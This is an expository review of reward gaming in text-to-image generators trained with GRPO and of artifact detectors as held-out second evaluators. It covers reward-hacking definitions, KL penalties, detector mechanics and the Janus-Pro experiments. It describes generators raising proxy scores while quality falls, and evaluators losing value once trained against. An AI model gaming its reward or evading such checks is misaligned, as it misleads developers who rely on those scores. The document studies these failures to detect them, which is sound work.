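# Artifact detectors as independent checks on reward gaming in generative models

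## Reward gaming in generators and the case for a second evaluator

A generator is a model that produces images, text, audio or video. Developers usually train it in two stages. First it learns to imitate a large collection of examples, then it learns to produce outputs that people like or that fit the request better. People cannot score millions of images during the second stage, so a reward model gives each image a score as a stand-in for human judgment, and training adjusts the generator to raise that score. Reward gaming, which most of the literature calls reward hacking, happens when the score rises while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls.

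An artifact detector is a model that detects signs that an output is machine-made, such as a duplicated hand, a warped bicycle, or a statistical pattern in the pixels that no viewer would notice. It might expose gaming that the reward model misses if the generator was not trained to satisfy it. Most of the relevant experiments concern text-to-image models.

### How a reward trains a generator

The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models that solve mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well a typical answer would score. GRPO drops that network and instead uses the average score of several answers to the same question. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, applied GRPO to flow matching models, which generate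 images from random noise in a few dozen small steps. The starting noise normally determines the picture, so they added randomness at every step to give the model varied pictures to learn from. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers that followed, including some on video, speech and 3D objects.

In each round the generator makes a group of $G$ images from one prompt, and the reward model gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each image then receives an advantage:

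$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage means the image scored above the group mean. The update makes the steps that produced above-average images more likely and those that produced below-average images less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the model.

Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes. The counting reward in Flow-GRPO is 1 minus the ratio of the counting error to the number requested, so images with four, three, two and one giraffe score 1.00, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.28, which gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The generator shifts towards the first two images, most strongly towards the first. If a giraffe in the first image has five legs, the image's advantage is still +1.34, provided the object detector counts that giraffe.

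Only relative scores matter here, so four images with scores of 0.803, 0.802, 0.801 and 0.800 get exactly the same advantages as the giraffes. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that image reward models often give nearly equal scores to similar images, so dividing by the standard deviation magnifies differences that may be meaningless. *OR Else* (2026) describes setting a minimum for the standard deviation, which guards against the most extreme cases. He, Ye and colleagues removed the division. That reduced the damage to image quality in their runs, but the images still scored below those of the untrained model on most of the measures kept out of training.

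### What the common rewards score

The rewards in general use fall into two families. Some predict human preference and others check one property of the image against the prompt.

- HPS, the Human Preference Score, estimates how much people would like an image, given its prompt. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, trained its third version on 1.17 million human choices between two images.
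- PickScore also predicts preference. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, trained it on the choices of people who were using a web app to make images from their own prompts.
- ImageReward, which *ImageReward* (2023) introduced, is a third preference model, built on a different vision-language network.
- Object detectors such as Grounding DINO score whether the requested things appear in the picture. The GenEval reward also checks their number, colour and position.
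- Text-reading rewards, or OCR rewards, compare the lettering in the image with the lettering requested. A sign that should read OPEN and reads OPFN has one wrong character in four and scores 0.75.

Preference models are imperfect even on familiar material. Kirstain and colleagues found that PickScore agreed with users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing. People also disagree with one another, and Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% among their annotators. Detectors and text readers involve fewer judgment calls, but each covers only one aspect of an image.

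Generators still learn to satisfy these rewards very well. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model that many of the experiments start from, scores 0.63 on GenEval before reward training. Flow-GRPO raises the score to 0.95, and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a later variant at 0.97. These scores don't show whether the training changed the images in other ways.

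### Two definitions of reward gaming

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares a proxy reward, the one that training raises, with the true reward that the designer cares about. A policy is a rule for choosing outputs; here it is simply the generator in a given state of training. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

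$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Reward gaming is possible when some change of policy improves the proxy reward but makes the true result worse. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot might value a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but reward the robot only for the attic. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

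Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all randomised policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Practically every real reward model is therefore hackable under this definition, so the definition is a poor guide to whether gaming has taken place in a particular training run.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object to it on the ground that it is too strict, and tie their own definition to a base policy, the model as it was before training on the reward. The proxy must first deserve the name: on outputs of the base policy, its scores must correlate positively with the true reward. This excludes a reward that was wrong from the start, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy $\pi$ trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the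 base policy did:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" describes a traffic simulator in which the designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed. With ordinary drivers, speed and short commutes go together. The self-driving cars trained on speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving fast while the cars on the ramps never arrived. Speed and short commutes no longer went together because training had led to situations that ordinary driving almost never produces. A preference model for images can fail in the same way, because it learned from images made by generators that had not yet been trained against it.

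This second definition suits the study of generators better because it describes an outcome that experimenters can look for. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes the image version, in which reward scores increase but people judge the images to be worse. The definition leaves out the milder case in which the score rises while quality stays the same. That case also counts as reward gaming here, because a developer who trusts the score is still misled.

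### The KL penalty

The standard defence is to train the generator to maximise the reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the generator before reward training. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) describes this penalty as a way to discourage reward hacking and to keep the model from forgetting what it could already do.

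He and colleagues use a known formula for the best possible solution to this penalised problem to show what the penalty can and cannot do. The ideal generator produces image $x$ with probability

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{proxy}}(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two images that the reference model makes equally often, and let the reward model score one of them 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.04$ the ideal generator makes the higher-scoring image about 12 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$ it does so 2.7 times as often. The ratio is the same whether the 0.1 reflects a better picture or a mistake by the reward model. A stronger penalty therefore holds back gaming and honest improvement together.

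He and colleagues found that the penalty slowed learning when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw the right number of objects. Accuracy started at 28% and after 2,000 steps reached 77% with no penalty, 56% with $\beta = 0.01$ and 41% with $\beta = 0.04$. On GenEval, the final score was 0.81 with a penalty of 0.01 and 0.94 without it. But the same penalty protected image quality. The images' HPSv3 score, which was not used in training, started at 9.70 and ended at 10.17 with the penalty and 6.91 without it.

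Studies disagree about how much reward the penalty sacrifices. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, Liu and colleagues trained for longer and reached 0.95 on GenEval both with and without the penalty. The image-quality score DeQA fell from 4.07 before training to 4.01 with the penalty and 2.77 without it. They conclude that the penalty does something that stopping early would not. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had found the opposite for language models, where the effect was "akin to early stopping", though they warned that the result might depend heavily on their settings. The difference may arise because a generator can learn to count without moving far from where it began, so longer training recovers the lost reward, while other tasks have no such solution nearby. Liu and colleagues still saw occasional gaming on certain prompts with the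 penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a different distance penalty, which they estimate with a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the new policy's behaviour from the old policy's. The developer must still choose the strength of any such penalty, and the reward curve alone gives no basis for the choice.

### Why a second evaluator

During training, the reward rises both when the images improve and when the generator games it, so the developer can't tell from the reward alone which is happening. Gao and colleagues studied this problem in language models, using a large reward model in place of human judges and treating its score as the true one. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained language models to raise the smaller models' scores. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Ordinary training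 has no such reference score. Human raters could supply one, but rarely at every stage of every run.

A second evaluator is another scorer that takes the place of the missing curve. Developers can put it to three uses.

Inspecting models after training is the least demanding use of an artifact detector. Liu and colleagues inspected their finished models with four other quality and preference scores, and the drop in DeQA revealed the damage in the run without a penalty. A detector used only for inspection is held out, meaning that its score is not used to train the generator or to decide which version to keep.

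Selection optimizes somewhat for the evaluator's score, because the developer keeps whichever version or image scores highest. Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore to choose among many candidate images, and human raters preferred its choices to the base model's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. But Gao and colleagues found that when picking the best of many samples, the true score can start to fall as the number of candidates grows.

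The evaluator can also become part of the reward. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) added a score for freedom from artifacts to the usual rewards. The generator then trains against that score as well and may learn to game it too. A method by He and colleagues compared the main reward with two other reward models and applied the KL penalty only to the images, about 10% of them, that the main reward rated suspiciously high. The other two scores were not part of the reward, but they steered training and so were no longer held out.

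A second preference model, though the obvious choice, is often a weak check on reward gaming. When Liu and colleagues trained a generator on PickScore without a penalty, none of their quality and preference scores fell, yet the generator began to produce nearly the same picture from different starting noise. They suspect that the scores overlapped too much with PickScore to reveal any harm to quality. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each pairing a clean picture with one containing artifacts for the same prompt. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. An artifact detector might fill this gap.

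Researchers usually rate detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random generated item as more machine-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If three generated images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two real ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the detector orders five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. A high AUROC shows that a detector separates generated images from real ones. To check for gaming, the detector must also score images as more machine-like when a generator starts to game its reward, which AUROC doesn't measure.

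The case for artifact detectors as such a check rests on four premises:

1. The detector responds to more than the fixed traces that a generation pipeline leaves in everything it produces.
2. Reward gaming changes a generator's outputs in ways that alter the detector's score.
3. The detector does not make the same errors as the reward model on the same outputs.
4. All of this stays true once developers use the detector's score to train the generator or to choose between versions of it.

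## What artifact detectors measure

The first premise holds only if a detector responds to more than fixed traces, which depends on what the detector measures. Researchers use "artifact" to mean flaws that people can see, statistical traces of the generation pipeline, or any departure from the distribution of real data. These often occur together, but a detector built for one can miss the others.

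### Visible flaws, generation traces and departures from real data

A flaw detector looks for visible flaws, which are things a person can see are wrong, such as a hand with six fingers or a chair with a melted leg. Developers either train one on human judgments of flawed images or prompt a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to look for flaws. ArtifactReward, the score that Hong and colleagues added to their rewards, comes from a prompted flaw detector. A flaw detector's score estimates how flawed a viewer would find the image, regardless of where the image came from.

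A generation trace is a statistical mark that a generator leaves in an image's pixels. It is usually too faint to see and appears in good and bad images alike. Forensic detectors, the usual tool for finding it, are classifiers trained on real and generated images. Their score estimates how likely an image is to have come from a generator like those in the training data, so an image with no visible flaws can still score high.

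A generator's output as a whole can depart from the distribution of real data even if each image is perfect. For example, one real street photograph in ten might show rain, while a generator asked for street photographs never includes it. The suitable detector for this kind of departure is a discriminator, which learns to tell one generator's current outputs from reference data. Some training methods keep updating the discriminator as the generator changes. The discriminator's score compares how common an image is among the generator's outputs with how common it is in the reference data.

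A watermark reader recovers a signal that someone embedded on purpose, whereas detectors infer traces from the file they receive, as Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*.

### The density ratio

The discriminator's score has an exact meaning in the ideal case. Let $p_{\text{real}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ be the probability densities of image $x$ among real images and among the generator's outputs, and let the discriminator $D(x)$ estimate the probability that $x$ is real. With equal numbers of real and generated images, the usual training objective rewards $D$ at each image by

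$$p_{\text{real}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log\bigl(1-D(x)\bigr).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_{\text{real}}/D = p_{\text{gen}}/(1-D)$, and therefore

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}.$$

The ideal discriminator's log-odds therefore equal the log of the density ratio. An image three times as common among real data as among the generator's outputs gets a score of 0.75 and log-odds of about 1.1. If the training set has unequal numbers of real and generated images, all log-odds shift by the same constant, so the ranking of images stays the same.

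Under this formula, an image scores as machine-made when the generator produces it more often than it occurs among real images, however good or bad it looks. Trained discriminators only approximate this ideal, and they can use only the differences that their network and training data let them detect.

### Three hard cases

A generated portrait can look flawless to every viewer and still carry a strong trace of the generator in its pixels. A flaw detector would pass it, but a good forensic detector would flag it with high confidence. The ideal discriminator would also flag it, because photographs almost never have that exact pixel pattern. A developer who mistook the forensic or discriminator score for a measure of quality would reject what may be the generator's best picture.

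A real photograph of a bicycle bent in a crash gives the opposite result. A flaw detector may well flag the twisted frame. A detector of generation traces has none to detect, because the pixels carry ordinary camera noise. The ideal discriminator would also classify the photograph as real if it used every pixel. A discriminator that used only coarse content features might not, because twisted bicycles could be more common among generated images than among photographs.

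The last case is a generator that answers every prompt with the same real photograph, copied pixel for pixel, so the image has no flaws or traces of generation. But the generator produces this image with probability 1, and if the photograph makes up one in a million of the reference data, the ideal discriminator gives it about a one-in-a-million chance of being real. A forensic detector trained on other generators would score it like any other photograph. Reward training can produce a milder version of this fault, as it did when the Flow-GRPO generator trained on PickScore lost its variety. A detector that scores single images for flaws or traces cannot detect this loss.

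### What an AUROC implies about the two distributions

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac12\int \bigl|p_{\text{real}}(x)-p_{\text{gen}}(x)\bigr|\,dx.$$

Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of images. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) uses the standard result that, with equal numbers of real and generated images, the best achievable accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\text{TV}$.

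A similar limit holds for AUROC. At any threshold, the detector flags some set of images. The share of generated images in that set can exceed the share of real images by at most TV. If $f$ is the share of real images flagged, the share of generated images flagged is therefore at most $\min(1, f+\text{TV})$. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the second share against the first, so

$$\text{AUROC} \le \int_0^1 \min(1, f+\text{TV})\,df = \tfrac12 + \text{TV} - \tfrac12\text{TV}^2.$$

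An AUROC of 0.90 thus requires a TV of at least 0.55, and an AUROC of 0.99 requires at least 0.86. A low AUROC does not imply a low TV, because it can result from a poor detector as well as from overlapping distributions. The generator that repeats one photograph has a TV of almost 1, yet a general forensic detector could easily fail to separate its output from real images.

The distance also depends on every other property of the test files, including how they were saved. If all the real images were JPEG files with compression marks and none of the generated ones had any, TV would be 1 whatever the pictures showed. A high AUROC shows that two collections differ but not why, and much forensic research is about finding the cause.

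### From frequency cues to large vision models

The earliest detectors of generated images exploited the way generators enlarge images. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which led image generation before diffusion models, build a picture by repeatedly upsampling a small grid of numbers. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, 2026) describes how this step leaves regular peaks in the image's Fourier spectrum, which breaks the image down into coarse and fine variation. Many diffusion models leave similar peaks because they work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and then use a decoder to turn it into pixels.

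Such cues work well on untouched files, but resizing and compression remove fine detail and much of the trace with it. The cues also differ between pipelines. In the comparison by Jia and colleagues, a 2020 detector based on the Fourier spectrum correctly classified 78.9% of images in ForenSynths, a benchmark of GAN-era generators, but 41.2% in the later GenImage benchmark, worse than guessing.

Reconstruction methods instead pass the image through a diffusion model and measure how well the model reproduces it. The model usually reproduces a generated image more accurately than a photograph, because the generated image is already close to what such models can make. The size of this gap depends on the reconstructing model and on any later editing of the image. DRCT, a 2024 reconstruction method, scored 89.6% overall on a benchmark of shared and recaptured images but 64.3% on the recaptured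 ones, which had passed through a new device such as a second camera.

Many recent detectors start from a vision foundation model, a large network trained for general image understanding. CLIP, for instance, learned to match images with captions, and DINOv3 learned from images alone. In the simplest design, researchers freeze the network and train only a linear classifier on the features it outputs. UnivFD did this with CLIP in 2023 and reached 70.6% on GenImage. These detectors transfer better to new generators, but it is harder to tell what they respond to.

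### Traces of the autoencoder

Nebioglu and colleagues tested what detectors respond to using inpainting, in which a model regenerates one masked part of a photograph. Most inpainting tools use an autoencoder. An encoder compresses the whole photograph into a latent, a diffusion model changes the masked part of the latent, and a decoder turns the whole latent back into pixels. The decoder therefore redraws even the unmasked parts of the photograph.

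Their method, inpainting exchange, restores every original pixel outside the mask and keeps all the generated content. A detector that responds to generated content should still flag the result. They used four photograph collections and three inpainting models to build 30,000 matched sets, each containing a real photograph, its inpainted version and its exchanged version. The median mask covered about 4% of the image.

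After the exchange, the accuracy of Corvi2023, a frequency-based detector, fell from 94.2% to 55.4%. Two commercial services, Hive Moderation and Sightengine, fell from 91.4% and 92.6% to about 55%. B-Free, whose designers had tried to remove such biases, was still 81.1% accurate overall, but only 56% accurate on images with masks covering a fifth of the picture or less. Blurring or JPEG compression reduced the commercial services' accuracy much less, so lower image quality alone doesn't explain the loss.

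To find the cause, Nebioglu and colleagues varied the generated content, the decoded background and the seam between them. The table gives the share of images that Corvi2023 flagged as fake.

| Image | Generated content | Decoded background | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | no | no | 0.01 |
| Real photograph passed through the autoencoder | no | yes | 0.91 |
| Inpainted image with the real content put back in the mask | no | yes | 0.88 |
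| Ordinary inpainting | yes | yes | 0.89 |
| Inpainting exchange | yes | no | 0.11 |
| Inpainting by a model without an autoencoder | yes | no | 0.10 |

The flagged share follows the decoded background almost perfectly and hardly changes with the generated content. In a separate breakdown, the autoencoder accounts for 97.3% of the change in the background's frequency spectrum and the diffusion model for 1.6%.

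The proposed mechanism is a loss of camera noise. Write a photograph as $x = s + n$, where $s$ is the scene and $n$ the random noise of the sensor. The latent $z$ is too small to store the noise. If training penalises squared error, the best the decoder can do is to output the average image compatible with the latent, $\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]$. The variance of real images splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(x) = \text{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Var}(x\mid z)\bigr].$$

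The decoder reproduces only the first part. The noise is in the second part, so decoded images have less fine-grained variation than photographs. This argument is approximate because modern autoencoders also train on other losses, but Nebioglu and colleagues found the same weakening in the autoencoders of newer models.

The trace is partly visible to people. In a test with 153 people, accuracy on inpainted images fell from 63.8% to 56.2% after the exchange. The drop was 15.5 percentage points for faces but only 0.6 for indoor scenes without faces, presumably because people notice small distortions around an eye or a mouth. Whether a trace is also a visible flaw thus depends partly on what the picture shows.

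These results concern edited photographs in which little of the image is new. With wholly generated images a detector has more to work with, though the decoder leaves its trace there too. Yanzhu Liu, Xiao Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting the Final Component of Generator Architectures for AI-Generated Image Detection*, show that this trace alone can be enough. They sorted 21 generators by the last component that produces pixels and chose three examples:

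- the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose decoder turns a continuous latent into an image;
- the tokenizer of Janus-Pro, whose final part turns a grid of discrete codes into an image;
- the denoiser of PixelFlow, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels.

Researchers passed real photographs through each generator component and trained detectors to tell the results from the originals. The two classes showed the same scenes, and no training image was made by a complete generator from a prompt. One detector, trained on only 300 processed photographs (100 per component) and 300 untouched ones, averaged 98.83% accuracy on 22 test sets from generators not used in its training.

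Two further tests are relevant to reward training. In the first, a detector trained only on photographs passed through HiDream-I1's autoencoder recognised full HiDream-I1 outputs with 90.5% accuracy. In the second, detectors still worked after the generator had been fine-tuned. The one trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder scored 99.7% on images from Stable Diffusion 2, and between 96.1% and 99.3% on four sets of satellite images from a fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning on new pictures is different from training on a reward, but both change what a generator draws. A score that stays high through such changes is useful for catching fakes, but it is a weakness for someone who wants to know how a generator has changed.

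### What detectors on foundation models respond to

Cozzolino and colleagues reached a different result for detectors built on a frozen foundation model. They trained linear classifiers on 162,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and as many photographs, then tested them on ten generators. The largest DINOv3 version averaged an AUROC of 0.988. It perfectly separated photographs from the images of PixelDiT, which has no autoencoder, so a decoder trace cannot be its only cue.

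One experiment used near-copies of 1,000 photographs, made with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, to isolate the cue behind a detector's score. The procedure runs the diffusion process backwards from the photograph to a chosen noise level, then forwards to a clean image. At low noise levels the copy looks almost identical to the original. As the noise level rose, the detector's score moved towards fake well before the content changed, so visible mistakes were not driving the shift.

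They then swapped frequencies between each photograph and a copy made at 40% of the full noise level. A hybrid with the copy's coarse variation and the photograph's fine detail still scored as fake, while the reverse combination moved towards real. The detectors rely mainly on low and middle frequencies, which explains why they tolerate compression and resizing. Passing photographs through the Stable Diffusion 1.4 autoencoder alone raised the false alarm rate only from 2.1% to 4.5%, whereas similar treatment had raised Corvi2023's rate from 1% to 91%.

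The copies also varied less than the photographs. Cozzolino and colleagues measured this with the effective dimensionality of the latents,

$$\text{ED} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Bigr),$$

where $p_j$ is the share of total variance along the $j$-th principal direction. If the variance spreads equally over four directions, the effective dimensionality is 4. If almost all of it lies along one, the value is close to 1. It fell as the diffusion model did more of the work, although it partly recovered at the highest noise levels. This suggests that diffusion models concentrate their output in fewer directions than real images occupy, though the origin of the low-frequency trace remains unknown.

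An image's content can also affect the score. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (Shuai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes "semantic fallback", in which a fine-tuned detector keeps grouping images by what they show, such as a person's identity, rather than by signs of forgery. The paper measures how much more similar CLIP's features are for two images of the same person than for images of different people. Fine-tuning reduced this gap from 0.333 to 0.317 on the face-forgery dataset used for training, but increased it from 0.385 to 0.398 and from 0.392 to 0.413 on two datasets not used for training.

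Images that the detector misclassified also had a larger share of their features along the directions that encode identity. This is only a correlation, so Shuai and colleagues removed some of this component and trained a simple classifier on the rest. The detection score rose from 66.4 to at most 67.8 on one unfamiliar dataset and from 65.7 to at most 67.0 on the other. Content seems to interfere with detection, but the gains are too small to explain most of the failure on new data.

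The two studies are compatible, because a detector can respond both to an image's content and to its other properties. Cozzolino and colleagues found that the score still changed when they held the content fixed. Shuai and colleagues found that content shaped the features when it varied. Most of their measurements were on manipulated faces and a CLIP network they had fine-tuned. Sensitivity to content complicates a detector's use as a check on reward gaming, because a generator that merely shifts towards different subjects may get a different score.

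### Transfer to new generators

*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tests how well detectors transfer to generators they were not trained on. Its 1.43 million images include the output of 42 text-to-image models. It bases each prompt on a description of a real image, so that the real and generated images show similar subjects, and applies the same quality filters to both.

For the hardest part, REALIS-Expert, they used the density ratio directly. They summarised content, quality and structure in 12 numbers per image and estimated from neighbouring images how common such images were in each class. They kept only those with

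$$\left|\log\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}\right| \le 0.5.$$

An ideal discriminator limited to these 12 numbers would score every such image between 0.38 and 0.62. Yet the selection lowered the average AUROC of existing detectors only from 0.826 to 0.809. Restricting the set to the hardest generators lowered it further, to 0.723. The detectors evidently relied more on pixel-level traces than on the broad features the selection had balanced, and those traces differ a great deal between generators.

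Training a detector on a particular generator made little difference to how well it detected that generator's artifacts. On one test split, detectors trained on REALIS by Gushchin and colleagues averaged 0.865 on generators included in their training data and 0.853 on the others. The average on the open generators in REALIS-Expert was 0.754, with scores from 0.86 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large-Turbo to 0.64 for Kandinsky 5. Kandinsky 5 and another difficult generator, Z-Image-Turbo, use the same autoencoder as the easier FLUX.1-dev. Sharing a decoder therefore doesn't make generators equally detectable, but these generators differ in too many other ways to show why.

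Detectability doesn't follow image quality either. Gushchin and colleagues compared images for the same prompts using HPSv3, PickScore and ImageReward. HiDream-I1-Full won most often on all three but was still fairly easy to detect, with an AUROC of 0.83. Kandinsky 5, the hardest to detect, ranked only fourth among the seven open generators in REALIS-Expert. A developer therefore can't use detector scores to tell which of two generators makes better pictures.

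Different detectors can also give opposite rankings of which generator appears to leave more artifacts. *FACT* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on balanced sets of real and generated images. Veritas, which reasons about visible patterns, was right on 76% of the images in the GPT-Image-1 set and 35% in the Z-Image-Turbo set. SDAIE, which learned from photographs and their camera metadata, scored 36% and 100% on the same two sets.

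### File format and image size

Artifact detectors can pick up differences in file handling instead of traces of generation. Nebioglu and colleagues cite work by Patrick Grommelt and others, who found that the real and generated images in detection datasets differ systematically in JPEG compression and resolution. A detector trained on such data can score well by recognising compression. To rule this out, Nebioglu and colleagues saved the real, inpainted and exchanged images using the same JPEG procedure.

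Even detectors trained on well-matched data perform worse when outputs are processed after generation. When Gushchin and colleagues applied random chains of compression, blur, noise and similar changes to REALIS-Expert, the average AUROC of the best detectors trained on REALIS fell from 0.87 to 0.65. The average for detectors used as published fell from 0.72 to 0.54.

Detectors also missed substantially more generated images in the two highest of five resolution groups. AUROC peaked at 0.808 for landscape images 1.35 to 1.5 times as wide as they were high, but the peak vanished when Gushchin and colleagues excluded Kandinsky 5, a generator that produces no images of that shape.

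Comparing one generator before and after reward training avoids much of this, since both versions normally produce files of the same size and format. The developer still has to save and resize both sets of files in the same way.

### What reward training leaves unchanged

The findings on autoencoders suggest a problem for the first premise. Most of the generators in question are latent models, which generate a latent representation that a decoder turns into pixels. If reward training changes only the part that generates the latent, the decoder's trace will stay the same. A detector that responds mainly to this trace should then give nearly the same score before and after gaming. This is an inference from how the systems work, and none of the forensic studies above tested it by scoring a generator before and after reward training.

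The GRPO update acts only on the denoising steps. The decoder runs once after the last step and makes no random choices, so the update doesn't change it. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training two large models, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4, on rewards through LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. The original weights stayed frozen.

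The inference has limits. Pixel-space generators such as PixelFlow have no separate decoder, and their last component is the denoiser, which reward training changes. Even a frozen decoder's trace can vary in strength with the picture. Nebioglu and colleagues found a much larger spectral change in cluttered indoor scenes than in portraits, so a generator that learns to add background detail could shift the score slightly. The score may also have little room to rise if the detector already flags 99% of a generator's images.

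Detectors like those Cozzolino and colleagues studied are more promising, because the traces they detect arise in the diffusion process that reward training modifies. Reward training can also change the overall look of images. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that training with PickScore alone led to a somewhat muted style that viewers would recognise as AI-generated. A detector sensitive to style might respond to that even if every object had the right shape.

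REALIS comes close to a direct test because it includes both FLUX.1-dev and SRPO, a version of FLUX.1-dev trained on human preferences. But Gushchin and colleagues put the two models in different splits and selected their images by different rules, so the results can't isolate the effect of preference training.

The first premise is therefore true of some detectors and false of others. A developer can easily screen for the difference by passing real photographs through the generator's own autoencoder and running the detector on the results. If the detector flags most of them, as Corvi2023 did, its score on the generator's images mainly reflects the autoencoder, which reward training doesn't change. If it flags few, as the DINOv3 detector did, its score at least depends on something that reward training could change.

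## Whether reward gaming leaves marks a detector can see

Some detectors respond to parts of an image that reward training can change, but the second premise also requires the detector's score to move towards "machine-made" when a generator games its reward. A full test would take one generator before and after training, have people confirm that quality fell while the reward rose, and run a detector on both sets of outputs. None of the experiments below does all three, and most use an AI judge in place of people.

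### Janus-Pro trained on four rewards

Hong and colleagues trained versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In separate runs of about 3,000 steps, the reward was HPS, Grounding DINO, both together, or ORM, a vision-language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt. They tracked eight scores throughout. HPS, PickScore, DeQA and an aesthetic score mainly measure how good a picture looks. Grounding DINO, ORM and VQAScore measure how well it matches the prompt, and UnifiedReward covers both.

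Each run mostly improved the scores closest to its own reward. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised that reward but lowered the preference, aesthetic and DeQA scores. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score, but the images matched the prompt less well. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run. Training on the combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains.

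A developer could have noticed this decline from a score in the other family, without an artifact detector. Such a decline doesn't prove gaming, because a generator that learns to make objects easy to detect will tend to draw plainer pictures, and some users would accept that trade.

The images gave stronger grounds for suspicion. HPS training produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Hong and colleagues also found structural flaws under all four rewards, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head, which are the kind of flaws an artifact detector looks for. But they showed only example pictures, and did not count the flaws or report how often the model made the same mistakes before this training. The training may therefore have added flaws or merely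 failed to remove them.

### How the flaw score responded

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to measure such flaws. It runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, and they optimised only the instruction given to the model. They started with about 200 labelled examples and a one-line question asking whether the image contains unrealistic-looking artifacts. In each round, a program collected the images the model misjudged under the current instruction, had a language model analyse those errors and rewrite the instruction, and kept the versions that gave the correct labels the highest probability. One resulting instruction lists irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles.

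The score comes from the probabilities of the answers "yes" (the image has artifacts) and "no":

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\log p_{\text{yes}}-\log p_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the image scores 0.67. Higher scores mean cleaner images.

None of the four rewards meaningfully raised this score during training, at either model size, and Hong and colleagues don't describe a fall either. That matters for the second premise, because a developer waiting for the flaw score to drop might never have received a warning. The developer would have had to treat the lack of improvement as the warning, but a flat flaw score is also consistent with real progress. If a generator learned to draw four giraffes when asked for four, and their anatomy got no better or worse, its reward would rise while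 its flaw score stayed flat.

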